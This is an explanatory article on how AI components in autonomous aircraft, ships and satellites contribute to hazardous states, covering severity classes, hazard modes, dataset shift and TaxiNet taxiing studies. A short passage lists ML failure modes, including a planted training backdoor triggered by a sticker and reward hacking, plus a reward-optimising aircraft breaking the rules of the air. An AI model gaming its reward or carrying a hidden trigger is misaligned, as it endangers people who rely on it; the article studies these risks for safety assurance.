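# How failures and anomalies of AI components put autonomous aircraft, ships and satellites into hazardous states

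## What is an AI component, and when is a vehicle in a hazardous state?

An autonomous vehicle carries out all or part of its task without a person steering it from moment to moment. Examples include drones that inspect mines, ships that hold their own course and satellites that correct their own orbits. For decades engineers wrote the software for these vehicles by hand. A growing share of it now comes from machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until it fits a set of examples, or from automated planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. An *AI component* is a part of the vehicle's software whose behaviour comes from one of these two methods. Engineers also call the learned kind machine-learnt or learning-enabled components.

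Most wrong outputs of such a component do no harm. A network that misses a boat in one camera frame often detects it in the next. An output matters for safety when it helps put the whole vehicle into a *hazardous state*, a state from which harm can follow if nothing intervenes.

### The loop from sensor to actuator

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the typical autonomous machine as a set of sensors, decision and control logic, communications and actuators. The logic can be split into two parts. The first uses raw measurements to estimate where the vehicle is and what surrounds it. The second decides on a route or a manoeuvre. The actuators (motors, rudders, thrusters) then move the vehicle, the sensors measure the new scene, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because each output changes the next input.

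AI components can be in either part of the logic. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Vidal Franco and Neophytides, 2026) lists perception, detect-and-avoid, guidance and control, and autonomous decision-making among the uses of AI in air mobility and space.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. Its neural network performs an estimation task, searching images from a forward-facing camera for "No Entry" signs so that the system can warn the crew before the aircraft enters a restricted area. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a small underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable while neural networks label the parts of its sonar images. On a surface ship, a network that detects other vessels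 in camera images does a similar job. The same workshop report also describes a debris-removal spacecraft with a camera, a robotic arm and a gripper. Its software has to decide where to grip the target.

### Learned, planned and hand-written software

That grasping software would be "autonomous" whether it chose the grip point with a trained network or with a geometric calculation that an engineer wrote out in full.

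Engineers write the rules in conventional autopilot code. For example, a simple autopilot on a ship compares the actual heading with the ordered one and turns the rudder in proportion to the difference. An engineer chose that proportion, and another engineer can find the line of code that applies it.

With an automated planner, engineers specify which actions exist, what each one does and what counts as success, and the program finds the plan. The result can surprise the people who built the planner. If their model is wrong, for instance because it overstates how long the battery lasts, the planner can return a plan that is valid in the model but may not work on the real vehicle. A learned component's behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights produced by training, rather than on rules written by engineers. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between symbolic AI, which includes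 agent programs that reason over explicit rules and goals, and machine learning as a compromise, because symbolic AI is often easier to understand and verify, while machine learning usually scales better.

The difference matters after an accident because the remedy depends on what failed. "The autonomy software failed" could describe a hand-written program that froze, a planner with an outdated chart or a network that missed a mast. The frozen program needs a code change, whereas the network may need new training data. Often no software is at fault, as when the trouble starts with an iced-up sensor.

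Learned components also depend on their training data matching the conditions they meet in use. Engineers therefore define an *operational design domain*, the place, weather, traffic and light for which they designed and tested the system. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, treats this domain as the bounds within which analysts can work out what harm a system might do. A vehicle and its AI component can have different domains, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, distinguishes between the two. For example, a drone might be fit to fly in drizzle while the neural network that processes its camera images has only processed dry scenes.

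Keeping a vehicle within its operating envelope is harder than defining that envelope. The National Academies point out that a vehicle may need computer vision to detect fog, and if a learned component does this, the check on operating conditions will also make mistakes.

### From fault to accident

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out engineers' standard vocabulary for how a small defect grows into a large event. A *fault* is the cause, such as a design defect. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that is wrong as a result. A *failure* occurs when the error reaches the output and the component stops delivering correct service. A fault can lie dormant until a particular input activates it, and many errors never reach the output.

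Suppose a drone inspects harbour cranes and relies on a neural network to detect obstacles in its camera images. The training images included almost no steel cables against a low sun. That gap is the fault, and it may lie dormant for months. One evening the drone turns west with a cable 40 metres ahead. The network's internal score for "obstacle" stays below the threshold, which is the error. The network then reports clear air, which is the failure. This failure is an external fault for the route planner, which works as designed but plans a straight path through the cable.

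The drone is now in a hazardous state, but there is no accident yet. If it flies at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). That leaves three seconds in which a later camera frame, a laser rangefinder or a remote pilot could still prevent an accident. Avižienis and colleagues make the general point that whether an error leads to a failure depends on the redundancy in the system and on whether the system uses the bad value before something overwrites it.

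The word "error" has several meanings. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on certifying large airplanes, it is a mistake by crew, maintenance staff or developers. Khlaaf follows a computing standard in which the error comes before the fault. In machine learning, "error" usually means the distance between a model's output and the right answer. The meaning of "failure" varies less. The FAA uses it for both *loss of function*, where the component delivers nothing, and *malfunction*, where it delivers something wrong. The missed cable is a malfunction. It is also a *latent* failure, one that nothing detects or announces when it happens, because an empty obstacle list looks the same whether or not the air is clear.

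Not all failures are hazardous, and an output can be hazardous even when the component has not failed. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, distinguish four ways a learned component can lead to a hazardous state, two of which involve accurate outputs.

### Severity classes and safety objectives

In aviation, a hazardous state of the aircraft is called a *failure condition*, which Pai treats as a synonym for "hazard". The FAA classifies failure conditions by their worst possible effect and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class, called the *safety objective*.

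| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | about 10⁻⁹ |

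("Hazardous" is here the name of one class. A vehicle in a hazardous state, in the general sense, may be in any of the four.)

If 1,000 airplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they log 90 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour would occur about nine times in that period. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number is 0.09, so the condition would most likely never occur. The FAA intends catastrophic conditions to be this rare, so that nobody expects one in the whole service life of the type.

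For the most severe class, the FAA requires both a low probability and a design in which no single failure can lead to a catastrophe. Designers have to assume that any single element can fail, however unlikely that is. Failures that nobody can show to be independent count as one. The FAA attached numbers to the scale in 1982 and still regards them as a supplement to engineering judgement. It does not require a calculation for minor conditions.

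EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has extended the scale to new kinds of aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, its rules for vertical take-off aircraft range from the same 10⁻³ for minor failures to 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones in the stricter certification category. Ships and satellites need not follow these figures. Avižienis and colleagues write that the number of severity levels, their names and their acceptable probabilities all depend on the application.

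The class depends on the whole vehicle and its crew as much as on the component. In Pai's braking example, losing the warning is only a minor condition, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour, because the pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves and the network is an extra layer. Pai derives from that objective how often the network may miss a sign in a single image. With no pilot on board, the same mistakes by the network would probably fall in a more severe class. EASA (2026) ranks AI systems by how work is divided between the AI and people, from level 0, where the AI only gathers and analyses information, to level 3, where it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

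### Why learned components strain the scheme

Certification traditionally treats hardware and software differently because they fail differently. Hardware fails *randomly*, as when a bearing wears out or radiation damages a chip, and with enough examples engineers can measure an average time between failures. Software failures are *systematic*, and wear plays no part in them. Khlaaf cites the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which attributes them to a definite cause that can be removed only by changing the design, documentation or a similar factor. For this reason, as Pai explains, aviation has set numerical failure targets for hardware only. Software gets a development assurance level, which prescribes how rigorously developers must specify, review and test it. The more severe the possible effect of a failure, the stricter the level.

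That approach works if someone can write down what the software should do and check the code against it. Smith and colleagues, drawing on work by Salay and Czarnecki, give two reasons why learned components are poorly suited to it.

Engineers use machine learning largely because they cannot write an explicit rule for the task. For example, no one has defined what a fishing boat at dusk looks like in terms of pixel values. The training data then has to serve as the specification, and the National Academies observe that it will always be incomplete because no project can collect every combination of inputs. For inputs that fall between the training examples, engineers have to assume that the model interpolates sensibly.

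A reviewer can also learn almost nothing from a neural network's weights about why it gave a particular answer, so the network can score well on tests while relying on a bad rule. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. If such a rule had been in hand-written code, an inspector could have found it by reading the code.

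Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that this tracing fails for a neural network, because no requirements document determines the network's weights. Regulators are still working on a replacement. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its guidance in June 2026, and the industry standard ED-324 had a target date of December 2026.

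A failure rate does not easily make up for a lack of process rigour, because a network does not fail the way a bearing does. According to Pai, a network that has stopped learning is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, so if it gets an input wrong once, it will get it wrong every time. Khlaaf describes machine-learning models as non-deterministic and doubts that hardware methods suit them at all. Pai's account is more exact for fixed networks, whose behaviour seems random from outside because a real camera hardly ever delivers the same image twice.

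A failure probability still makes sense, provided that the chance comes from the world and not from the network. Pai defines it as

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is how often the input occurs, and 1(x) equals 1 if the network gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Return to the harbour drone and suppose that its network fails on cables against a low sun and on nothing else. Over farmland perhaps one image in 100,000 shows such a scene; among cranes it may be one in 1,000. The probability of failure is then a hundred times higher in the harbour, although not a single weight has changed. A failure rate for a learned component therefore holds only for a stated mix of conditions. When that mix departs from the training data, engineers speak of *dataset shift*.

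Systematic failure also makes carrying a spare less effective. A spare bearing helps because two identical bearings seldom break at the same time, but two identical networks that receive the same picture will both miss the cable. This is a *common-cause failure*, and it counts as a single failure under the FAA's definition.

### What a vehicle can fall back on

Since some failures will get past the safeguards, safety depends heavily on whether the vehicle has a *safe fallback state*, a condition it can enter and hold when something goes wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call a system "fail-halt" if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by stopping. Factory robots can often work this way.

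A fixed-wing aircraft needs airspeed to stay up, and a multirotor drone can hover only until its battery runs down, so the fallback for either has to be a landing. Landing requires working control, some knowledge of position and a clear place to come down. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone that, after losing its signal, has to retrace its path without satellite navigation and land. The drone flies this fallback autonomously too, and can still hit the walls on the way back. The FAA's rule reflects this problem by treating a condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic by default.

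A ship has more time than an aircraft, because it can slow down or stop its engines and will normally stay afloat while someone works out what went wrong. But a large ship travels a long way before it stops, and then it drifts with wind and current. Drifting may be acceptable for hours in open water. In a narrow channel, or just upstream of a bridge, a ship without propulsion is already in a hazardous state, and automatically stopping the engines could be the worst available response. Anchoring helps only where the water is shallow enough and the bottom holds the anchor.

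A satellite has the most developed fallback of the three. In *safe mode*, it typically shuts down nonessential systems, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from the ground. It needs no thrust to stay in orbit, so engineers may have days or weeks to study the problem. They can send new software but can rarely replace a broken part, and a satellite that has used up its fuel or drained its battery beyond recovery is usually lost. Safe mode is also suitable only when waiting is harmless, which may not be true for a debris-removal spacecraft a few metres from its target, because both objects keep moving and could collide.

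## In what ways can an AI component's output be hazardous?

Smith and colleagues describe four *hazard contribution modes*, or ways an AI component's output can lead to a hazardous state. They sort the modes by whether the developers expected the output and whether it was accurate.

A hazard contribution mode differs from a failure mode, the older term for a way in which a part can fail. Some failure modes never endanger the vehicle, and a table of failure modes can omit an output that violates no requirement but still leads the vehicle into a hazardous state. Smith and colleagues want analysts to use both.

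### Accurate, acceptable and safe

These three words sound like grades on one scale, but each involves a comparison with a different reference.

An output counts as accurate if its distance from the best possible output is within the *accuracy bound*. For a network trained on labelled examples, the best output is the true value. In reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones, the best output is the action that earns the most reward. The *requirement* is the largest error that the specification allows, and an output with a larger error has failed. To set the *safety threshold*, engineers work out how far the whole vehicle can stray before harm becomes possible, then allot part of that margin to the component.

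An invented example shows how the three can differ. Suppose a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway. Its developers call an estimate accurate if it is within 0.5 metres of the truth, and the specification allows an error of up to 2 metres. The pavement ends 7.5 metres from the centreline. The outer wheels are 3 metres from the middle of the aircraft, and the steering can wander by 1 metre even with a perfect estimate, which leaves 7.5 − 3 − 1 = 3.5 metres for the network's error before a wheel can leave the pavement. On one stretch, builders have put up a fence 4.4 metres from the centreline, and the same calculation leaves only 0.4 metres.

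| Error of the estimate, towards the fence | Accurate? (0.5 m) | Meets the requirement? (2 m) | Safe on the full width? (3.5 m) | Safe beside the fence? (0.4 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.45 m | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 1.2 m | no | yes | yes | no |
| 2.5 m | no | no | yes | no |
| 4.0 m | no | no | no | no |

An error of 0.45 metres counts as accurate under the developers' definition, yet beside the fence it could make the aircraft lose a wheel. On the full width, even an error of 2.5 metres, which violates the specification, has no consequences. The two columns describe the same network and differ only in the fence. Smith and colleagues draw their thresholds as simple ranges, but concede that real boundaries may have much more complicated shapes, especially for components that sort images into classes.

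### The four modes

In this scheme, an output is *expected* if the component performs at least as well in service as it did in validation, on the kinds of input that the requirements cover. *Unexpected* performance is behaviour that nobody anticipated and validation never revealed, including effects that appear only when the component interacts with the rest of the system.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the **expected and accurate** mode with a car that keeps itself in lane. Roadworks have moved the lanes, but the old markings are still faintly visible. The network finds an old marking and measures the distance to it correctly, so the car drifts into the neighbouring lane. Engineers know that roadworks confuse drivers, so they could have included such scenes in the training data.

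In the **expected with error** mode, the same car is on a normal road. Small errors from the sensors, their placement and image processing add up, so the network estimates that the lane edge is farther away than it is. A steering correction meant to keep the car in its lane then steers it out of the lane. This mode includes outputs that fail the requirement and outputs that meet it, like the 1.2-metre error beside the fence.

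The example of the **unexpected and accurate** mode is an unmanned aircraft that learned collision avoidance by reinforcement learning. It is permitted to bank left, and in some encounters doing so earns the highest reward. A piloted aircraft appears head-on at short range, in uncontrolled airspace. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. The pilot does so, but the unmanned aircraft banks left. Because they face each other, both turn towards the same airspace.

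In the **unexpected with error** mode, for example, a car's network that detected pedestrians well on average during validation misses one in dark clothing against a dark background at night, so the car does not brake.

All four of Smith and colleagues' examples are untested thought experiments. In the head-on case, the left turn is "accurate" only in the sense that it scores best under a reward that left out the rules of the air, and an engineer could just as well call the reward wrong. Calling the turn accurate is still useful, because a test that checks the aircraft's actions against the same reward would pass it every time. Developers need another reference, such as the rules themselves, to discover the problem.

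The line between expected and unexpected failures is less clear, because it depends partly on what the developers knew at the time of the failure. Suppose validation shows that a network detects 98% of pedestrians. Its developers expect it to miss 2%, so a miss in service should count as expected. But if nearly all the misses involve dark clothing at night, the average hides a condition in which the network hardly works. This is why Smith and colleagues class their example as unexpected. If the developers had tested that condition separately, the same miss would have been expected.

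Developers can largely prevent expected modes with better data, objectives and tests. They can't collect training images of conditions they haven't thought of, so for unexpected modes Smith and colleagues put more weight on detection and recovery while the vehicle is operating.

### Where hazardous outputs come from

Some causes arise during development. Engineers may know that a condition leads to hazards and still fail to represent it in the training data, as with the roadworks. The data may also be unbalanced. For example, a collision-avoidance policy trained on thousands of crossing encounters but only a handful of head-on ones gets little training in the rule for head-on encounters. Limited validation then fails to catch the gap, for instance when the tests cover only a few approach angles, aircraft types and speeds.

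The training objective can also leave out the safety threshold. Developers often train estimators by minimising the average squared error, which is calculated the same way for a fenced taxiway as for a wide one. This can favour the more dangerous of two networks. In an invented example, two networks are tested on 100 images from the full-width taxiway. The first is wrong by 1 metre on every image, so its average squared error is 1. The second is wrong by 0.2 metres on 99 images and by 9 metres on the last, for an average of (99 × 0.04 + 81) / 100, or about 0.85. The second network has the lower average, although it is the only one that can put a wheel on the grass. Smith and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the objective for known precursors of hazards. They also warn that more varied training data, another common remedy, can keep the training from settling on a solution.

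Other causes appear in operation, when conditions differ from the training data. Training data has a joint distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each input *x*, such as an image, occurs together with each correct answer *y*. Dataset shift is a change in this distribution between training and operation, and it has three common forms.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a taxiway looks different after nightfall, but an aircraft 2 metres off the centreline is still 2 metres off. Smith and colleagues treat rare edge cases, such as the pedestrian in dark clothing, as a special form of covariate shift.

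Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a research report for the FAA, give figures for this kind of shift. Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown, using a network that estimates the offset from the centreline and the heading. The images come from a flight simulator, and the networks' developers shrank each to a grid of 8 by 16 grey squares. A network trained only on afternoon images had an average squared loss of 3.3 on other afternoon images, 3.9 in the morning and 68.9 at night. (The loss combines errors in offset and heading, so it does not convert into metres.)

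Shift explains only part of the night-time loss. A network trained only on night images still had a loss of 21.6 at night, more than six times the loss of a network trained and tested on afternoon images. Training on all four conditions (morning, afternoon, overcast and night) reduced the night-time loss to 15.7. The dark images were harder to read regardless of the training data, so collecting more night images would not fully solve the problem.

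In *prior shift*, how often each correct answer occurs, P(y), changes, while the distribution of images for each answer, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, a detector might flag 99% of images that show an obstacle and 1% of images that don't. If half the images in its test set show an obstacle, 99% of its alarms are genuine. On a real taxiway, where perhaps one image in 1,000 shows an obstacle, only about 9% are. The detector's error rates haven't changed, but if a vehicle brakes hard at every alarm, most of its hard braking would now be for false alarms.

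In *concept shift*, the correct answer for a given input changes, so P(y | x) changes. If a mechanic refits the camera a little to one side, an image that used to mean "on the centreline" now means "half a metre to the left". The images may look normal, so this form is hard to notice from the inputs alone. Smith and colleagues define concept shift as any change in the joint distribution, which would include the other two forms. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) defines it more usefully as a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs.

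### Late, missing, flickering and overconfident outputs

The four modes describe the size of an error and whether anyone expected it. They do not distinguish several other properties of an output that matter just as much for a moving vehicle.

A correct output can be hazardous if it arrives late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists stale estimates and communication delays among the faults that can turn an acceptable action into unsafe motion. If the taxiing aircraft in the earlier example rolls at 10 metres per second with its nose 3 degrees off the centreline, it moves sideways at about half a metre per second. A perfect estimate that reaches the steering one second after the camera took the picture is therefore already about half a metre wrong, which is more than the margin beside the fence. An overloaded computer could cause such a delay. Schnitzer and colleagues list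 missing hardware requirements as an AI hazard because AI systems can need a lot of computing power.

A missing output can also be hazardous. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) considers an underwater vehicle that takes no action, so the current pushes it off its path. One possible cause is a sensor that delivers no data. In the runway system of Paul and colleagues, the network produces no estimate when a protective filter, working as intended, blocks images that differ too much from the training data. They rate the complete loss of estimates as catastrophic, the same class they give to dangerously misleading estimates.

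Flickering is a property of a series of outputs. A detector that recognises an obstacle in only every second image may still be adequate if the next function combines several images. In Pai's runway-sign detector, for example, any response without both the right box and the right label counts as a miss, and separate logic decides from the recent hits and misses whether to confirm a sign.

Flicker can also prevent a check from reporting a failure. Paul and colleagues use three cameras, each with its own network, and require the flight management system to announce a failure when the three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If the estimates repeatedly disagreed for nine cycles and then agreed for one, that requirement alone would never trigger an announcement.

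A component is overconfident when it reports too little uncertainty with its answer. An estimate that is 1.2 metres wrong does little damage if the stated uncertainty is 2 metres and the aircraft slows down in response. If the stated uncertainty is 10 centimetres, the aircraft has no basis for slowing down. Schnitzer and colleagues list missing or faulty confidence values as a separate hazard. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that even good confidence values help only if later functions act on them.

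A sound output can also be hazardous if people use it for something it wasn't designed for. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) has analysts check whether the user plans to use an output as its designer intended. A network built to warn a crew about runway signs could do that well and still be unfit to control the brakes.

### Other lists of AI failures and hazards

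*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft and Harvard, is the best-known earlier list. It divides 17 failures by whether an attacker is involved. Eleven are intentional. In one, an attacker plants a hidden trigger during training, so that a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever a particular sticker is on it. Four of the eleven involve the theft of data or models and need not change an output, so they matter more for privacy than for how a vehicle moves.

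The other six are unintentional, which Siva Kumar and colleagues define as cases where a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That phrase would fit the left-banking aircraft. The six are reward hacking (earning the reward in a way the designers did not want), harmful side effects, distributional shift, naturally occurring images that a network misclassifies, common corruptions such as fog or noise, and incomplete testing. As an example of distributional shift, they cite an experiment in which programs learned to avoid lava in a simulated world but no longer avoided it when the experimenters moved it slightly.

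Incomplete testing is an odd item in this list because it describes the development process, not a component's output. In *Failure Modes in ML* (2019), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Pai observed that many of the entries were component failures, while others were flaws in the development process that could cause those failures. He asked whether it was common to combine the two.

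Pai's question is a serious objection for anyone who wants to trace an accident. A network that misses the centreline at night would appear twice in the Microsoft list, under distributional shift and under incomplete testing, and an analyst who counted both would record one event as two failures. In the scheme that Pai published with Smith and Denney the next year, the missed centreline is a hazardous output, and distributional shift and incomplete testing are its causes. The output is classed as unexpected and with error if nobody had tested the network in the dark.

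Schnitzer and colleagues (2023) list 24 "AI hazards" and label ten as procedural, eleven as technical and three as socio-technical, meaning that they also involve social values such as privacy. They use "hazard" to mean a root cause, whereas in aviation it means a state of the aircraft. The technical group also mixes causes, such as incorrect data labels, with effects, such as unreliable behaviour in rare cases. A follow-up about a driverless train, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), calls the entries "AI safety concerns" instead, which avoids the conflict with the aviation meaning.

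For road vehicles, ISO (2024) distinguishes output insufficiencies of AI elements from systematic errors and random hardware errors. BSI, the British standards body, applies that standard to a network that reads traffic signs, covering only errors caused by the network's own limitations. It assumes that engineers handle hardware failures and faults in the underlying computer separately. This distinction helps after an accident, because a damaged chip could also cause a misread sign.

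More recent lists have mostly moved away from the outputs of components in vehicles:

- *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sorts hazards by features of the AI system, such as its reasoning, autonomy and knowledge.
- *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) has categories for noisy inputs, changing environments and adversarial attacks, which overlap with the causes above, alongside much broader ones such as malicious use.
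- *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats the practices of the organisations that build and deploy AI as hazards in themselves.
- Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) and the 2026 update, which adds seven categories, deal with software agents that use online tools and operate computers.

Aviation has a more basic disagreement, over whether a trained model has failure modes at all. The committees writing the industry's AI standard could not agree on this, Pai (2023) reported in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to the same mailing list. Engineers have long had the same argument about conventional software. EASA's guidance accepted that trained models have failure modes, which Pai thought contradicted the agency's position on conventional software.

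Paul and colleagues regard an occasional wrong answer to an unfamiliar image as acceptable behaviour for a neural network, and not necessarily a failure. But by their definition, any network behaviour that can contribute to a failure condition of the aircraft is also a failure condition of the network. The analysis therefore includes hazardous outputs even if they break no requirement, but analysts must study the aircraft before they can list the network's failure conditions.

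Smith and colleagues likewise say that their four modes are not meant to be complete, and describe them as a guide to thinking systematically about causes and effects. They also say that the safety effects of a mode cannot be generalised, because these depend on the component, its connections, the vehicle and the surroundings. For example, the unmanned aircraft that banks left is in no danger if the other aircraft is still 5 kilometres away. At 300 metres, the outcome depends on how quickly both aircraft turn and whether either can still reverse the turn. A component's contribution also often depends on what other components do, which Smith and colleagues do not analyse.

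## How does a wrong output turn into a hazardous state?

A wrong output endangers a vehicle by changing how it moves, and the danger usually takes time to develop. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres per second and steers by a neural network that processes five camera images a second. The nose points 2 degrees to the right of the centreline, but the network estimates that the aircraft is centred and pointing straight ahead, so the steering makes no correction. The aircraft drifts sideways at 10 × sin 2°, or about 0.35 metres per second. If the outer wheel has 3 metres of pavement to spare, it reaches the edge after about 8.6 seconds, when the network has made 43 wrong estimates in a row. If the estimate from the tenth image had been correct, the aircraft would have been only 0.7 metres off course and could have steered back.

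### Errors that fade and errors that build up

Whether an error fades depends on how the steering responds to it. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second with two equations:

sideways speed = v · sin θ

turn rate = tan(−0.013 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂)

Here v is the speed and θ is the true heading relative to the centreline, in radians. The network estimates the sideways offset as p̂, in metres, and the heading as θ̂. The minus signs make the aircraft turn back towards the centreline.

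If the network misreads the heading by 2 degrees in a single image, the aircraft turns at about 0.9 degrees per second for a fifth of a second, so its heading changes by less than 0.2 degrees. It turns back once the estimates are correct again, and never gets more than about 3 centimetres from the centreline.

If the same 2-degree error persists while the position estimates stay correct, the aircraft settles about 1.2 metres to one side, where the two terms in the steering equation cancel. A persistent 3-metre error in the position estimate moves the aircraft 3 metres off the centreline, although the estimates show it centred. If both estimates stay at zero whatever the aircraft does, as in the opening example, the steering does not correct the drift.

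A control loop can therefore be stable, meaning that errors do not grow without limit, and still hold the vehicle in the wrong place. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) analyses the two properties separately. It represents the network with a statistical model of its errors and derives a condition under which the vehicle's motion stays stable on average.

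Tests with random errors can easily miss the dangerous case, because random errors partly cancel out. Lin and colleagues showed this with a simulated lunar rover whose position estimates get worse the longer it drives in the dark. They ran 10,000 trajectories with random errors from each starting state. These tests missed many starting states from which the worst possible sequence of errors, within the same limits, leads to a collision.

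### TaxiNet: steering an aircraft by camera

Much of the research on this process uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for taxiing. A camera on the right wing faces forward, and a neural network, the only learned part of the system, estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from each image. A hand-written controller then uses these estimates to steer.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested the whole loop in the X-Plane flight simulator, which drew the camera images and calculated the aircraft's motion. Their toolkit, VerifAI, varied the starting position and heading, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Some runs started as much as 8 metres away, so the researchers gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres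 and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met this requirement only 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of runs it left the runway. The researchers deliberately included difficult starting positions, headings as much as 30 degrees off and a wide range of weather, so these figures do not estimate an accident rate. Boeing also did not tell the university team which images it had used for training, so that the team would have to find the gaps itself.

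It found three main problems. The system consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It veered off where another runway crossed the test runway and interrupted the painted markings. On clear afternoons its performance fluctuated. The team traced this to the aircraft's own shadow in the images, and the fluctuations disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. Such a shadow is dangerous because it stays in view for image after image, so it can cause the kind of persistent error that builds up.

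The team replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading and repeated the failed runs. Every run succeeded, so they attributed all the failures to the network. Retraining it on a more varied set of images of the same size raised the success rate to 82% and cut runway departures to 3.9%. Another version, trained on more evenly spread conditions, succeeded in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%. The two retrained networks followed the centreline almost equally well, but the first left the runway more than six times as often. We can't conclude from either rate that the remaining failures are harmless, and the more evenly trained version still failed at the intersection.

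Simulation can find failures but cannot prove that there are no others. Its results also depend on how closely the simulator's images resemble real ones. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) avoided simulating images by replacing the camera and network with a table of probabilities. They divided the taxiway into five bands and the heading into three (left, straight and right). To fill the table, they ran the network on 11,108 images from Boeing and counted how often it chose each band for each true position and heading. It chose the correct position band for 62% of images and the correct heading for 70%.

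A program called PRISM used this table, along with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, to calculate the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres from the centreline, and so leave the taxiway, or turn more than 35 degrees away from the centreline.

The published probabilities are enough to work through one route to failure by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The network estimates the position correctly with probability 0.842 and wrongly estimates that the aircraft points left with probability 0.304. Together these outputs make the controller turn right, with probability 0.842 × 0.304, or about 0.26. The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right. If the network next estimates that it is on the centreline (0.339) and pointing left (0.107), the controller turns right again and the aircraft exceeds the heading limit.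 This second pair of errors has a probability of about 0.036, so the whole two-step route has a probability of 0.26 × 0.036, or roughly 1%.

This calculation treats each image as an independent draw from the same table. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the images must be independent and representative, and that conditions must not shift. Fremont's shadow violates independence, since an image with a misleading shadow is usually followed by another. Such correlation also makes it harder to set an error rate for a network. The model of the aircraft is coarse too. It moves the aircraft in whole bands, ignores changes in speed and includes no other traffic. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyses the same system but allows the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. It therefore doesn't need representative images, though it also considers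 errors that the network may never make.

### How light changes the odds

A single table also hides differences between conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets and built a separate table for each. The network got the heading right in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

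The network's mistakes in the dark were also lopsided. Among dark images of an aircraft that was centred and pointing straight, it classified 499 correctly and 621 as centred but pointing to one particular side. In the bright set, the corresponding numbers were 964 and 44. The most common answer for such an aircraft in the dark was therefore wrong, which matters for steering because errors to the same side do not cancel out.

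Watson and colleagues then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would deviate too far over two consecutive stretches of 20 time steps each. The aircraft started centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9.

| Light in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
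| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Both sets of images pooled | 0.307 |

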